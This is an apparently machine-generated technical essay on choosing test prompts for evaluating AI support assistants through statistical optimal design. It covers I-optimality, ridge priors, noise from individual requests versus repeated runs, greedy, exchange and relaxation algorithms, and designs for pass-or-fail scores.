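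If regions have similar relative spreads, a widely used compromise is to make each region's sample size proportional to the region's size raised to a power between 0 (equal samples) and 1 (proportional samples). Michael Bankier proposed this in 1988 and recommended a power of 0.3 or 0.5, according to Hidiroglou's *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (2025). The square-root rule uses a power of 0.5, so an evaluator who adopts it for I-optimality gets an allocation that survey statisticians already consider reasonable.

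### Describing a prompt by numbers

Categories treat all refund requests alike, including the easy ones. Finer predictions require finer features.

An evaluator can set some features of a prompt directly. From one refund request, the company could write versions in English and Welsh, at 20 and 200 words, in a polite and an angry tone. These eight prompts would form a factorial experiment. The instructions around the request are another factor the evaluator can set. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ranked five language models on eight datasets, first with the same instructions for all and then with instructions tuned to each. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged only 0.23, and a different language model came first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.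 With five language models and one tuning run each, some of the difference between rankings may be due to chance. Still, a company that plans to rewrite its assistant's instructions after testing should vary them in the test. Otherwise it should test with the exact instructions it will deploy.

Other features describe what a prompt requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and atypicality, which is low for items that resemble common training data. GPT-4o scored 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on each demand, using a scale from 0 to 5 or above. A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer was to guess. The researchers ran 15 language models on the items and fitted a random forest, which averages many decision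 trees, to predict each model's successes from the 19 numbers.

They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the language model passed than to one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On unseen items from the same benchmarks, the demand scores reached 0.84 on average. A language model fine-tuned on the question text did equally well but took 300 hours to train on one processor, while the random forest took four seconds. The demand scores held up better on new material, reaching 0.81 on tasks left out of the fitting and 0.75 when whole benchmarks were left out. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the same annotations to predict risk before a language model answers.

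A third option is a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Embeddings are easy to compute and need no rubric, but the results are mixed. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) combined four kinds of embedding with three kinds of predictor for each of 41 language models. They fitted the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested them on the rest. Most of the 492 combinations performed close to chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Predictions for a different benchmark were worse.

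Yet in Zhou and colleagues' comparison a simple embedding scored 0.81, probably because their items came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty. A predictor could use an item's benchmark to estimate how hard the item was. Telling hard questions from easy ones within one benchmark is harder, and a support log is probably more like a single benchmark than a mix of 20.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested both embeddings and judged features on four sets of programming tasks for agents. It predicted the difficulty of new tasks from their features, using item response theory, in which the chance of success depends on an agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. With both kinds of feature combined, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84. But these figures pool strong and weak agents, and a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.66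 to 0.73. For a single agent that baseline would score 0.5, so the features contribute less than 0.84 suggests.

The same experiments show which features to collect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, features judged from the problem statement alone gave 0.79. Adding the code repository, the tests and the correct solution raised this to 0.85. Similarly, the support company would describe the customer's order record and the relevant policy along with the message. A one-line refund request can be trivial or very hard depending on the customer's account.

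All of this makes the linear predictor that the I-criterion assumes harder to justify. In *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, random forests explained about 40% of the variation in performance between prompts and consistently beat linear predictors. The company could allow for curves and interactions by adding squares and products of the features, as the engineer did with temperature and pressure. But 18 demand scores with all their squares and pairwise products need 190 coefficients. With 200 random requests, Mourtada's lower bound σ²p/(n − p + 1) is about 17σ², which is too large for the predictions to be useful.

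### More coefficients than runs

The formula fails with embeddings. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predicted question difficulty with a linear formula on embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and it worked about as well as estimating each question's difficulty from answers to it. But they had 217,268 questions and the answers of 172 language models, while the support company has only 200 tests of one assistant.

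Each test adds one matrix f(x)f(x)' to the information matrix X'X and gives information about one direction in feature space, so 200 tests cover at most 200 of the 4,096 directions. The coefficients can change by any amount along the remaining directions without affecting the fit to the test results. X'X therefore has no inverse, and the average prediction variance σ² tr[(X'X)⁻¹B] is undefined whichever 200 requests the company picks.

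Ridge regression repairs this. Instead of minimising the squared errors alone, it minimises the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. As *λ-Regularized A-Optimal Design and its Approximation by λ-Regularized Proportional Volume Sampling* (2020) explains, this gives a unique answer even when the runs do not cover every direction. It also has a Bayesian reading: the evaluator assumes before testing that each coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. The criterion becomes

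σ² tr[(X'X + λI)⁻¹B]

where I is the identity matrix. Yu and colleagues use this form. The general idea is older, and *Optimal Design of Experiments on Riemannian Manifolds* (2019) credits Vuchkov with introducing ridge regression into optimal design in 1977, for cases with fewer runs than coefficients.

The ridge criterion covers bias as well as variance. Ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero, so its predictions are biased. Shoham and Avron split the expected squared error into the two parts. If we average over the assumed distribution of the coefficients and write A for X'X + λI, the sum is

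σ²λ tr[A⁻²B] + σ² tr[A⁻¹X'XA⁻¹B] = σ² tr[A⁻¹B]

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. They sum to the criterion because λI + X'X equals A, which cancels one of the inverses.

Suppose the company expects Welsh, the language of 1% of requests, to shift the assistant's score by roughly 10 points in either direction, and a single score has noise with a standard deviation of 40 points. Then λ is 40²/10² = 16. If the company knew all the other coefficients, the variance of the Welsh effect after m Welsh tests would be 1,600/(m + 16), which is 100 with no tests, 94 after one and 62 after ten. The prior assumption has the same weight as 16 imaginary tests that showed no effect. A design without any Welsh requests now gets a finite score, but the Welsh part of the design's score depends entirely on the company's guess about the size of the effect.

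Ridge also makes the design depend on the features' units, which plain I-optimality does not. The penalty applies equally to all coefficients, so measuring length in hundreds of words instead of words changes which requests the design selects. Evaluators can rescale every feature to the same spread, but that amounts to assuming each feature matters about equally.

That assumption is questionable for embeddings. Yu and colleagues prove that minimising their criterion is equivalent to choosing the inputs whose feature vectors best reconstruct all the others, with a penalty on large weights. The design therefore covers the main ways the texts differ, such as topic and language. But whether a customer writes one day before or after the refund deadline may decide the right answer and hardly change the embedding.

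A shorter list of relevant features is often a better remedy. In *Embedding by Elicitation*, Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) search for good system prompts, the standing instructions given to an assistant, with only 30 evaluations per task. They reject standard embeddings because a predictor can learn almost nothing about thousands of dimensions from so few results. Instead, a language model proposes a handful of relevant properties, such as how the prompt handles uncertainty, and rates each prompt on them from 0 to 1. Across ten tasks, this approach had the best overall results of the methods they compared. However, it revises the properties as scores arrive, whereas a company building a fixed test set must choose them beforehand. Results from older assistants could help the company choose. They could even supply the features directly, as a vector for each item that records which language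 models passed it.

Older results can also supply the prior. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each test as a coin flip with an unknown chance of success and use a large collection of programs to learn which chances are common. A few passes nearly certify ordinary code, which usually passes everything or nothing, but they are weak evidence for a prompt because prompts are often nearly right. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, five passes out of five would raise the expected rate only to 86%. Their method instead builds its prior from the most similar tasks and prompts in the collection, which suits a company better than that assumption.

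### What counts as noise

If the engineer makes two batches at the same settings, the difference between them is noise. For prompts there are two sources of noise, and they call for different tests. We can write a score as

score = f(x)'β + u + e

The term u is the part specific to a request that its features don't explain, and it stays the same each time the company runs that request. Two refund requests can have the same topic, length and language, and one of them can still contain a trap. The term e changes from run to run, because a language model generates text partly at random and a grader can be inconsistent. When each request runs once, the noise variance σ² in the design formulas is σᵤ² + σₑ², the sum of the variances of u and e.

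Suppose the company tests m refund requests r times each. The variance of the average score is

σᵤ²/m + σₑ²/(mr)

For a fixed total of mr runs, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is smallest when each request is run once (r = 1). Testing 100 different requests once each is therefore at least as good as testing 20 five times each, and usually better. If an assistant always passes half of the possible refund requests and always fails the rest, the first plan gives a standard error of 5 percentage points and the second gives 11. If it instead has a 50% chance of passing any request on each run, both plans give 5. Running each request only once can't distinguish these two cases.

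A replicate in the engineer's sense is therefore another request with the same features, not another run of the same prompt. Repeated runs of one prompt measure only σₑ², so an evaluator who uses them to estimate σ² will report confidence intervals that are too narrow. In the example where each request always passes or always fails, the estimated noise would be zero.

Ge and colleagues' results suggest that u is large. When they fitted each programming task's difficulty from the agents' results on it, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 from features. This comparison overstates the improvement because the fits used the same results they were predicting. Even so, much of what the features don't explain seems to come from the task rather than from random variation between runs.

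This limits what any design can achieve. The I-criterion measures uncertainty about f(x)'β, the average score of requests with given features. The score of one new request also includes its own u and e, so the expected squared error is σ² plus the average prediction variance. With 20 features and 200 random tests, this error is about 1.10σ². A design that cuts the average prediction variance by 30% lowers it to 1.07σ², a reduction of less than 3%. Predicting individual requests much better requires finding features that explain part of u.

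Repetition is worthwhile when one exact prompt matters in itself. If the company's website has a "Where is my order?" button that sends the same text every time, and 15% of requests come from it, the company should test that prompt many times. Similarly, Hidiroglou describes a "take-all" group of firms that are so large or important that a business survey always includes them. Repetition also helps find prompts that fail only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines whether the wording or embeddings of prompts that passed a few runs, or the results of similar prompts, indicate which ones to run again.

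Truong and colleagues note that answers depend on the sampling temperature (how much randomness the language model uses), any worked examples in the prompt, and whether the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. Their predictor leaves these settings out. An evaluator can hold them at their deployed values or vary them as factors, but letting them change uncontrolled between runs only increases the noise variance σ².

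### Requests that nobody designed

In a log, prompt features are correlated. For example, most of the Welsh requests might also be short and about deliveries, so the pool would contain hardly any long Welsh complaints about refunds. Zhou and colleagues found this in their benchmarks, where very few items made demands on only one scale.

Correlated features do less harm to prediction than to estimating separate effects. The earlier approximation for random samples, σ²p/n, holds however strongly the features are correlated. If Welsh requests are always short, the company cannot separate the effect of Welsh from the effect of brevity, but it can still predict short Welsh requests. Its predictions become less reliable when the combinations of features change, for example when long Welsh requests start to arrive. The company can create new combinations by translating or rewriting requests, though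 customers might never write anything like the results. Extreme items are also worth checking, because an I-optimal search favours unusual feature values, and in a log these may come from someone who pasted in a whole email thread.

Customers also decide the mix of requests, which can change after release. Suppose the share of account-security requests rises from 10% to 30%, and orders fall from 80% to 60%. The earlier square-root allocation of 58, 21 and 21 tests then has an average prediction variance of 0.029σ², compared with 0.048σ² for the proportional allocation of 80, 10 and 10. The square-root rule is safer here because it already gave the rare topics more tests. The company can compute these variances in advance for any mix it considers plausible by changing B.

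Conversations cause a deeper problem because a customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply. The old log contains reactions to the old assistant, so if the company replays those messages, the new assistant has to continue a conversation it would not have started. If a language model plays the customer, its tendencies become part of the test. Either way, the company cannot know the features of the later turns before the run. It can describe a conversation only by its starting point, such as the customer's goal and account details, and everything that happens afterwards goes into u and e.

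### What usage data can supply

A company without a log must estimate its target distribution from other people's data. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have published breakdowns of what people use their chatbots for. The category rule needs only the share of requests in each topic and the standard deviations. A predictor with several features needs more, because B contains averages of products of features. If 10% of requests concern refunds and 30% are not in English, the share of non-English refund requests could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Finding the actual share requires individual requests or a table that crosses the two features.

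Collections of real requests fill that gap only if they keep the original frequencies. *AD-Bench* (2026), a test of agents for advertising analytics, began with 2,000 requests from real users. Cleaning and removing duplicates left 823, and further curation left 225. Removing duplicates makes sense for a benchmark, since testing the same question 50 times is wasteful, but a question that 50 customers asked should count 50 times in the target distribution. An evaluator using such data for design should compute B before removing duplicates and choose the test items afterwards.

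A request's text may not be enough to run it, either. The right answer to "how did my campaign do last week?" changes every week, so *AD-Bench* records the steps an expert took and repeats them on current data to produce a new reference answer. A support company would need to do the same for questions about parcels in transit, and would also need a copy of each customer's account as it stood when the request was made.

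Some data is unavailable because it is private. Truong and colleagues give the example of hospitals, which cannot share their data with one another, so each would have to estimate its own B. In principle, a hospital could publish B and keep the requests private, since the criterion uses nothing else about the target distribution. Publishing B would reveal little if the features were few and broad, but if they were many and detailed, a single entry might describe one patient.

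Past usage also reflects what people believed the old system could do. Customers who learned that last year's assistant mishandled refunds will have phoned instead, so the log will contain fewer refund requests than a better assistant would receive. More logged data won't correct this, so the company has to decide how many refund requests it expects and put that number into the target distribution.

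## Algorithms for choosing prompts from a finite pool

Once the support company has a feature vector for every request in its candidate pool and a moment matrix B for its target distribution, it can score any test set with tr[(X'X)⁻¹B]. Scoring every possible set to find the best one is infeasible, because there are about 6.5 × 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 items from 10,000.

*Near-Optimal Discrete Optimization for Experimental Design* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) lists I-optimality among the criteria for which finding the best set is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and one is unlikely to be found. Practical methods therefore look for a good set, and some also give a limit on how far it can be from the best.

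### What one more item is worth

Most of these methods need to know how much the average prediction variance falls when the company adds one item. Write V for the current (X'X)⁻¹ and f for the new item's feature vector. The new information matrix is X'X + ff', and inverting it from scratch for every candidate would be slow. Let v = Vf and h = f'Vf, and try an inverse of the form V − c·vv'. Since X'Xv = f and f'v = h, multiplying out gives

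(X'X + ff')(V − c·vv') = I + [1 − c(1 + h)]·fv'

This is the identity matrix when c = 1/(1 + h), so the new inverse is V − vv'/(1 + h). Multiplying by B and taking the trace gives

drop in average prediction variance = σ² · v'Bv/(1 + h)

The numerator is large when the new item's prediction shares uncertainty with the predictions for many target requests. The denominator, 1 + h, is the variance of the new item's score before the test, in units of σ². The 1 comes from noise and the h from uncertainty about the coefficients. For removing an item, the plus sign becomes a minus, and the average prediction variance rises by σ²v'Bv/(1 − h).

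Greedy addition applies this formula repeatedly. Its inputs are the feature vectors, the number of tests n, B and a small ridge term λ. The ridge term makes the information matrix invertible before the first few tests have been added.

```
V ← (1/λ) I
S ← empty set
repeat n times:
    C ← V B V
    for each item i in the pool and not in S:
        gain(i) ← f_i' C f_i / (1 + f_i' V f_i)
    j ← the item with the largest gain
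    add j to S
    V ← V − V f_j f_j' V / (1 + f_j' V f_j)
return S
```

With 20 features, computing each gain takes about 800 multiplications. Choosing 200 requests from 10,000 therefore takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The best-known guarantee for greedy selection is that it achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain. This holds for criteria with diminishing returns, such as facility location, where an item never helps more after others are in the set. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a survey, notes that A-optimality lacks this property in general, and so does I-optimality. Suppose the company cares only about the effect of Welsh. Testing an English refund request alone gives no information about that effect. But if the company has already tested a Welsh refund request, the English one helps separate the effect of Welsh from the effect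 of refunds, so its gain rises from zero to a positive value.

The survey gives weaker guarantees that allow for such cases, but even a 63% guarantee would permit a set much worse than the best one. If the ridge criterion starts at 10σ² and the best set reduces it to 0.1σ², a set that achieves 63% of that reduction still leaves it at about 3.7σ².

### Four tests worked by hand

Suppose the only feature is a message's length x, coded as −1 for very short, 0 for ordinary and 1 for very long. The feature vector is (1, x). Ordinary messages make up 80% of the target, and each extreme makes up 10%. Then x averages 0 and x² averages 0.2, so B has 1 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The company can run four tests.

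| Test set | Information matrix | Average prediction variance (÷ σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | diagonal 4, 4; off-diagonal 0 | 1/4 + 0.2/4 = 0.30 |
| −1, 0, 0, 1 | diagonal 4, 2; off-diagonal 0 | 1/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | diagonal 4, 1; off-diagonal 1 | 1/3 + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0.60 |

The first set is the best possible, because four tests cannot bring the variance of either the constant or the slope below 1/4. Four random requests would all have ordinary length 41% of the time, and then the company could not estimate the slope.

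So the best set contains no message of the kind that makes up 80% of the traffic. This is safe only if a straight line describes how success depends on length because, as in the reactor example, tests at the two extremes cannot reveal a curve. The company can guard against a curve by adding x² to the features. The best set is then −1, 0, 0, 1, with an average variance of 0.60σ², twice the figure for the straight line.

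Greedy addition does not find the best set for the straight line. With a tiny λ, it first picks an ordinary message, because a single test is most useful on the most common case. It then adds one message from each extreme, followed by a second message from one of the extremes. The resulting set is −1, 0, 1, 1, with a variance of 0.345σ². Greedy addition never removes an item, so it keeps the ordinary message even though that message is a poor choice in a set of four.

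### Swapping items and changing them

Exchange methods can correct that mistake. Valerii Fedorov's 1972 version starts with any set of n items. At each step it calculates the effect of swapping each item in the set with each item outside it, makes the best swap, and stops when no swap helps. In the example above, it would replace the ordinary message with a second message from the other extreme and reach 0.30σ². With 100 items chosen from 10,000, each step compares 990,000 swaps. A faster variant by Cook and Nachtsheim goes through the chosen items one by one and makes any helpful swap as soon as it finds one.

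The final set is a local optimum, meaning that no single swap improves it, though changing two items at once might. In *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design*, Lau and Zhou (2020) cite a proof that such sets can be arbitrarily bad for A-optimality. They also prove that exchange comes close to the best set if some near-best set spreads its information fairly evenly over the directions in feature space and n is large enough compared with the number of features.

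Coordinate exchange, which Meyer and Nachtsheim introduced in 1995, needs no list of candidates. It starts with random settings for every run, then changes one factor of one run at a time and keeps each change that lowers the criterion. For example, it might move the third batch from 160 to 172 °C. One pass over n runs and K factors solves nK one-dimensional problems. It too guarantees only a local optimum. *Generating Exact Optimal Designs via Particle Swarm Optimization* (Walsh and Borkowski, 2022) reports that several authors recommend thousands of random starts.

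Coordinate exchange changes one feature of a design point at a time. This works for a reactor, which an engineer can set to 172 °C, but the company can't adjust a logged request in the same way. If it changes a request's language feature from English to Welsh and keeps everything else fixed, the result may not match any request in the log. If the features are embeddings, the changed list of numbers may not match any text at all. Coordinate exchange does suit prompts that the company writes itself from adjustable parts, such as language, length and tone. For logged requests, the algorithm has to swap whole requests.

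### Borrowing methods made for A-optimality

Much of the theory and some of the software cover A-optimality, which minimises tr[(X'X)⁻¹]. Filová and Harman (2018), in *Ascent with Quadratic Assistance for the Construction of Exact Experimental Designs*, show how to use them for I-optimality. First factor the moment matrix as B = LL', where L is a square matrix that standard software can compute. Then replace every feature vector f with g = L⁻¹f. The information matrix becomes L⁻¹X'X(L')⁻¹, and the trace of its inverse is

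tr[L'(X'X)⁻¹L] = tr[(X'X)⁻¹LL'] = tr[(X'X)⁻¹B]

An A-optimal set for the new features is therefore I-optimal for the old ones. Changing the features this way is called whitening, because over the target distribution each new feature has an average square of 1 and the product of any two different new features averages 0. In the four-test example, whitening multiplies x by 1/√0.2, or about 2.24. The set of extremes then has an information matrix with 4 and 20 on the diagonal, and 1/4 + 1/20 is again 0.30.

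B must have an inverse, so the company first has to drop any feature that duplicates others. If it uses ridge regression, it must also transform the ridge term from λI to λL⁻¹(L')⁻¹. Adding plain λI after whitening implies a different assumption about the coefficients.

Whitening gives a guarantee for greedy removal, which starts with the whole pool and discards the least useful item at each step. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a result that, for A-optimality, the final value is at most (N − p + 1)/(n − p + 1) times the value for testing all N items in the pool. With n = 100 tests, N = 10,000 items and p = 50 features, that factor is 195. When the pool is also the target, testing everything gives an average variance of only σ²p/N, or 0.005σ², so the guarantee is about 0.98σ². This is almost the same as Mourtada's lower bound for the average variance under random sampling, so even in the worst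 case greedy removal should do at least about as well as a typical random sample. Its running time grows with the square of the pool size.

### Allowing fractions of a test

Convex relaxation replaces the yes-or-no choice for each item with a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to n. Because the average variance is convex, a solver can get arbitrarily close to the best fractional solution. Allen-Zhu and colleagues' solver starts with equal weights. At each step it computes f'M⁻¹BM⁻¹f from the equivalence theorem for every item, raises the weights where this is large, lowers the others, and rescales. A step takes about as much computation as one step of greedy addition, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues ran 100 steps for criteria like this one. *A Randomized Exchange Algorithm for Computing Optimal Approximate Designs of Experiments* (2018) instead describes a method that shifts weight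 between pairs of items, and for A-optimality it gives a formula for the amount.

The fractional solution gives a lower bound on the variance of any real test set, because every real set is also an allowed set of weights (all zeros and ones). This bound is useful even if the company never uses the fractional solution to choose items. If greedy addition finds a set with a variance of 0.084σ² and the relaxation gives 0.080σ², no other set can have a variance more than about 5% lower, so the company can stop searching.

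To get a real test set, the company has to round the weights to 0 or 1. It could draw items at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, but an unlucky draw may leave some features barely covered. Allen-Zhu and colleagues start with any n items and swap them until the set has nearly as much information in every direction as the fractional solution. They prove that the result is within a factor of 1 + 8ε of the best set when n is at least 5p/ε², for any ε up to 1/3. For 20 features, this requires at least 900 tests, and the guaranteed factor at 900 is 3.7. They did not try to tighten these constants, and their method worked in practice with as few as 1.2 tests per feature. *Experimental Design Using Interlacing Polynomials* (2024) describes a random rounding method, proportional volume sampling, that has a better guarantee for A-optimality. The factor is n/(n − p + 1), or about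 1.10 for 200 tests and 20 features.

For small pools, solvers can sometimes find the exact optimum. Sagnol and Harman (2015), in *Computing Exact D-Optimal Designs by Mixed Integer Second-Order Cone Programming*, express optimal design problems, including I-optimality, in a form that commercial solvers can handle. These solvers rule out many sets at once and can prove that the set they return is optimal. Filová and Harman put the practical limit at about a thousand candidates, even with fewer than ten coefficients.

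### How the methods compare

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested several methods on artificial pools with 50 features. The table shows the average prediction variance for 100 chosen items and the running times. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (best of ten samples) | 92.7 | 97.6 |
| Relaxation, then weighted random draw (best of ten) | 56.4 (5 s) | 47.5 (10 min) |
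| Fedorov exchange | 47.8 (3 min) | too slow |
| Greedy removal | 43.3 (12 s) | 34.7 (20 min) |
| Relaxation, then swapping | 44.5 (9 s) | 34.3 (10 min) |

In the larger pool, the best method cut the variance by 65% compared with random sampling, and by 85% with only 60 tests. However, the researchers built these pools so that some items carried far more information than others, and the reduction may be smaller for a log of support requests.

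Fedorov exchange performed erratically. In the smaller pool with 60 tests, it stopped immediately with a set that couldn't determine all 50 coefficients, and with 250 tests it did slightly worse than random sampling. An obvious remedy is to start from the result of greedy addition instead of a random set. The company could do this with its 10,000 requests and 20 features, then use the relaxation to check how much the result could still improve.

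When the factors are adjustable, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less. In *Revisiting the effect of greediness on the efficacy of exchange algorithms*, Gullion and Walsh (2023) compared three algorithms on 21 small problems with up to three factors and 16 runs. They ran coordinate exchange and a version that adjusts a whole run at once, using each 10,000 times per problem. For particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial designs move towards the best ones found so far, they used published results. All three were about equally likely to find a design with at least 95% I-efficiency.

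These comparisons measure only the variance formula. *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design* (Chen and Biros, 2025) also tests the resulting predictions. Chen and Biros chose images from three standard collections before seeing any labels, fitted a classifier to the labels of the chosen images, and measured its accuracy. Their relaxation-and-rounding method beat competing methods in most settings. They also cite an image classifier whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending only on which one labelled image per class it received.

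### Unequal costs and near-duplicates

Some requests cost much more to test than others. A password question may need only an automatic check, while a disputed refund may need a copy of the customer's account and an expert grader. Greedy addition can account for this by repeatedly choosing the item with the largest gain per unit of cost until the money runs out. By the same reasoning, when requests are sorted into categories, the number of tests in category k should be proportional to sₖ√(qₖ/cₖ), where cₖ is the cost of one test. If account-security tests become four times as expensive, their number should halve relative to the other topics.

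The ratio rule can perform badly when one item would use most of the budget. Suppose the company has $100 and can buy a $1 test that lowers the variance by 0.02σ² or a $100 test that lowers it by 1σ². The rule selects the $1 test, which leaves too little money for the other. *Optimal experimental design* describes a safeguard that runs greedy selection both with and without dividing by cost and keeps the better set. When returns diminish, this achieves at least 32% of the largest possible gain.

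Relaxation can handle several limits at once. Filová and Harman used it to choose from 111,534 wine reviews, with a predictor based on each wine's quality score and the logarithm of its price. The selection had to include exactly one wine from each of 42 countries, cost at most $1,000 in total and have an average quality score of at least 90. Their method solves a series of simpler approximate problems. It reached the same I-optimal set from five random starts, in at most four steps of under four seconds each. The company could use the same kind of limits to require a minimum number of requests per topic and cap the total grading cost.

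Near-duplicates cause a subtler problem because the variance formula treats each one as an independent test. If fifty customers sent almost the same message, those items have nearly the same feature vector and probably share the same hidden difficulty, the term u from earlier. Testing several of them is therefore little better than running one request several times.

This problem particularly affects I-optimal sets because they often include several items at the same extreme. In the four-test example, the best set includes two very long messages, which in a real log could be copies of the same pasted email thread. Allowing each item only once does not prevent this if the copies count as separate items. The company should compute B from the full log, then group near-identical texts and keep one from each group in the candidate pool.

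## Pass-or-fail answers and the model being tested

The formulas so far assume that every score has the same noise variance σ². Pass-or-fail scores break this assumption. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so if the assistant passes requests with certain features with probability p, the variance of each score is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 if the assistant passes half of these requests and 0.0099 if it passes 99% of them. The noise therefore depends on the success rate, which is what the company is trying to find out.

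### Information in a single answer

A linear formula also suits probabilities badly, because it can predict a success rate of 110%. Logistic regression applies the formula to the log odds instead:

log(p/(1 − p)) = f(x)'β

Log odds of 0 correspond to a success rate of 50%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98%. Going from 0 to 1 raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, but going from 4 to 5 raises it by only about one.

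Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the information from one run for a whole family of such predictors. It is f(x)f(x)' times a weight, and the weight is the squared slope of the expected score against the linear formula, divided by the variance of the score. In logistic regression the slope and the variance are both p(1 − p), so

weight = [p(1 − p)]²/[p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

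The weight is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. One test of a request that passes half the time gives as much information about the coefficients as 25 tests of requests that pass 99% of the time. Almost any plausible coefficients would predict a pass on an easy request, so a pass rules out very few of them.

The weights matter little when success rates are between 30% and 70%, because they then range only from 0.21 to 0.25. Atkinson and Woods cite a 1988 result by Cox that the ordinary linear designs are close to optimal when the factors have small effects, since the weights are then similar. A company whose assistant does about equally well on everything can use the earlier methods unchanged.

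### Errors in log odds and errors in probability

The company has to decide whether it wants to keep errors small in the success rate or in the log odds. Suppose n tests in one category have a success rate of p. The variance of the estimated success rate is p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of the estimated log odds is 1/(np(1 − p)). At p = 0.5, the first variance is at its largest and the second is at its smallest.

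The two scales can lead to opposite test sets. Suppose three topics are equally common and the assistant's success rates on them are 50%, 90% and 99%. I-optimal design then splits 200 tests as follows.

| Success rate | Tests, if errors in probability matter | Tests, if errors in log odds matter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 111 | 26 |
| 90% | 67 | 43 |
| 99% | 22 | 131 |

If the company wants to send doubtful requests to human staff, it should use the probability scale, because the difference between 98% and 99% won't change whether it sends a request to them. On the log-odds scale, the step from 99% to 99.9%, which cuts the failure rate tenfold, is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. That scale makes more sense when failures are so expensive that such a cut is worth a lot.

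### Designing a test set around a guess

On either scale, the best test set depends on the success rates, which the evaluator needs test results to estimate. The simplest solution is to guess the coefficients and choose the design that would be best if the guess were correct. Statisticians call this a locally optimal design.

Atkinson and Woods show how much efficiency a design can lose when it is based on a bad guess. With one factor and a wide enough range, the D-optimal design for logistic regression puts half the runs where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. (For an ordinary straight line, it would put them at the two ends of the range.) The experimenter has to guess where those success rates occur. If the guessed slope is 0.5 and the true slope is 2, the runs land where success is almost certain or almost impossible. The design is then only 5.7% efficient, so it needs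 more than 17 times as many runs as the right design. Guessing 2 when the true slope is 0.5 gives an efficiency of 41.5%. As a rough guide, Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping runs where the success rate is between 15% and 85%.

Li and Deng (2018), in *EI-Optimal Design*, extended I-optimality to these predictors. They average the squared error of the predicted success rate over any target distribution, and they call the criterion "elastic" because the usual definition counts every input in the region equally. A small change in log odds changes the success rate by about p(1 − p) times as much. The criterion is therefore approximately

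average prediction variance ≈ tr[J⁻¹A]

Here J is the information matrix, the sum of p(1 − p)f(x)f(x)' over the test set. A is the average of [p(1 − p)]²f(x)f(x)' over the target distribution. Replacing A with the earlier moment matrix B gives the log-odds version.

Once the company has guessed the success rates, it can reuse its existing software by multiplying each candidate's feature vector by the square root of p(1 − p), replacing B with A, and setting σ² to 1. Greedy addition, exchange and relaxation then work as before.

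Li and Deng's own algorithm finds the best shares of runs:

1. Start with one more candidate input than there are coefficients, and give each some share of the runs.
2. Multiply each share by the square root of p(1 − p)f(x)'J⁻¹AJ⁻¹f(x), rescale the shares to add up to one, and repeat until they settle.
3. Calculate p(1 − p)f(x)'J⁻¹AJ⁻¹f(x) for every candidate. If the largest value exceeds tr[J⁻¹A], add that candidate and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

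In this algorithm, J is the information per run. The stopping rule uses the equivalence theorem with the new weights, and Li and Deng prove that the algorithm converges to the optimum if the pool contains the right inputs. For logistic regression with three factors, the algorithm took 53 seconds on a million candidates and about ten minutes on eight million.

### What a wrong guess costs

The message-length example from the previous section, with 80% ordinary messages and 10% at each extreme, shows the risk. Suppose the company expects the assistant to pass 98% of very short messages, 88% of ordinary ones and 50% of very long ones, which correspond to log odds of about 4, 2 and 0. The company could have the pattern backwards, and the assistant might pass only half of the very short messages because they leave out the order number.

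The table shows the square root of the average prediction variance for 200 tests, in percentage points of success rate.

| Test set | Very short | Ordinary | Very long | Error if the guess is right | Error if it is backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the traffic | 20 | 160 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Extremes only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Best for the guess | 0 | 130 | 70 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
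| Best on average over both patterns | 55 | 90 | 55 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The extremes-only set was best for a straight line with constant noise. Here it barely beats the traffic mix, because half its tests are requests that almost always pass. The locally optimal set is clearly better than both if the guess is right. If the guess is backwards, the set contains none of the messages the assistant often fails, and its error is more than twice that of the traffic mix.

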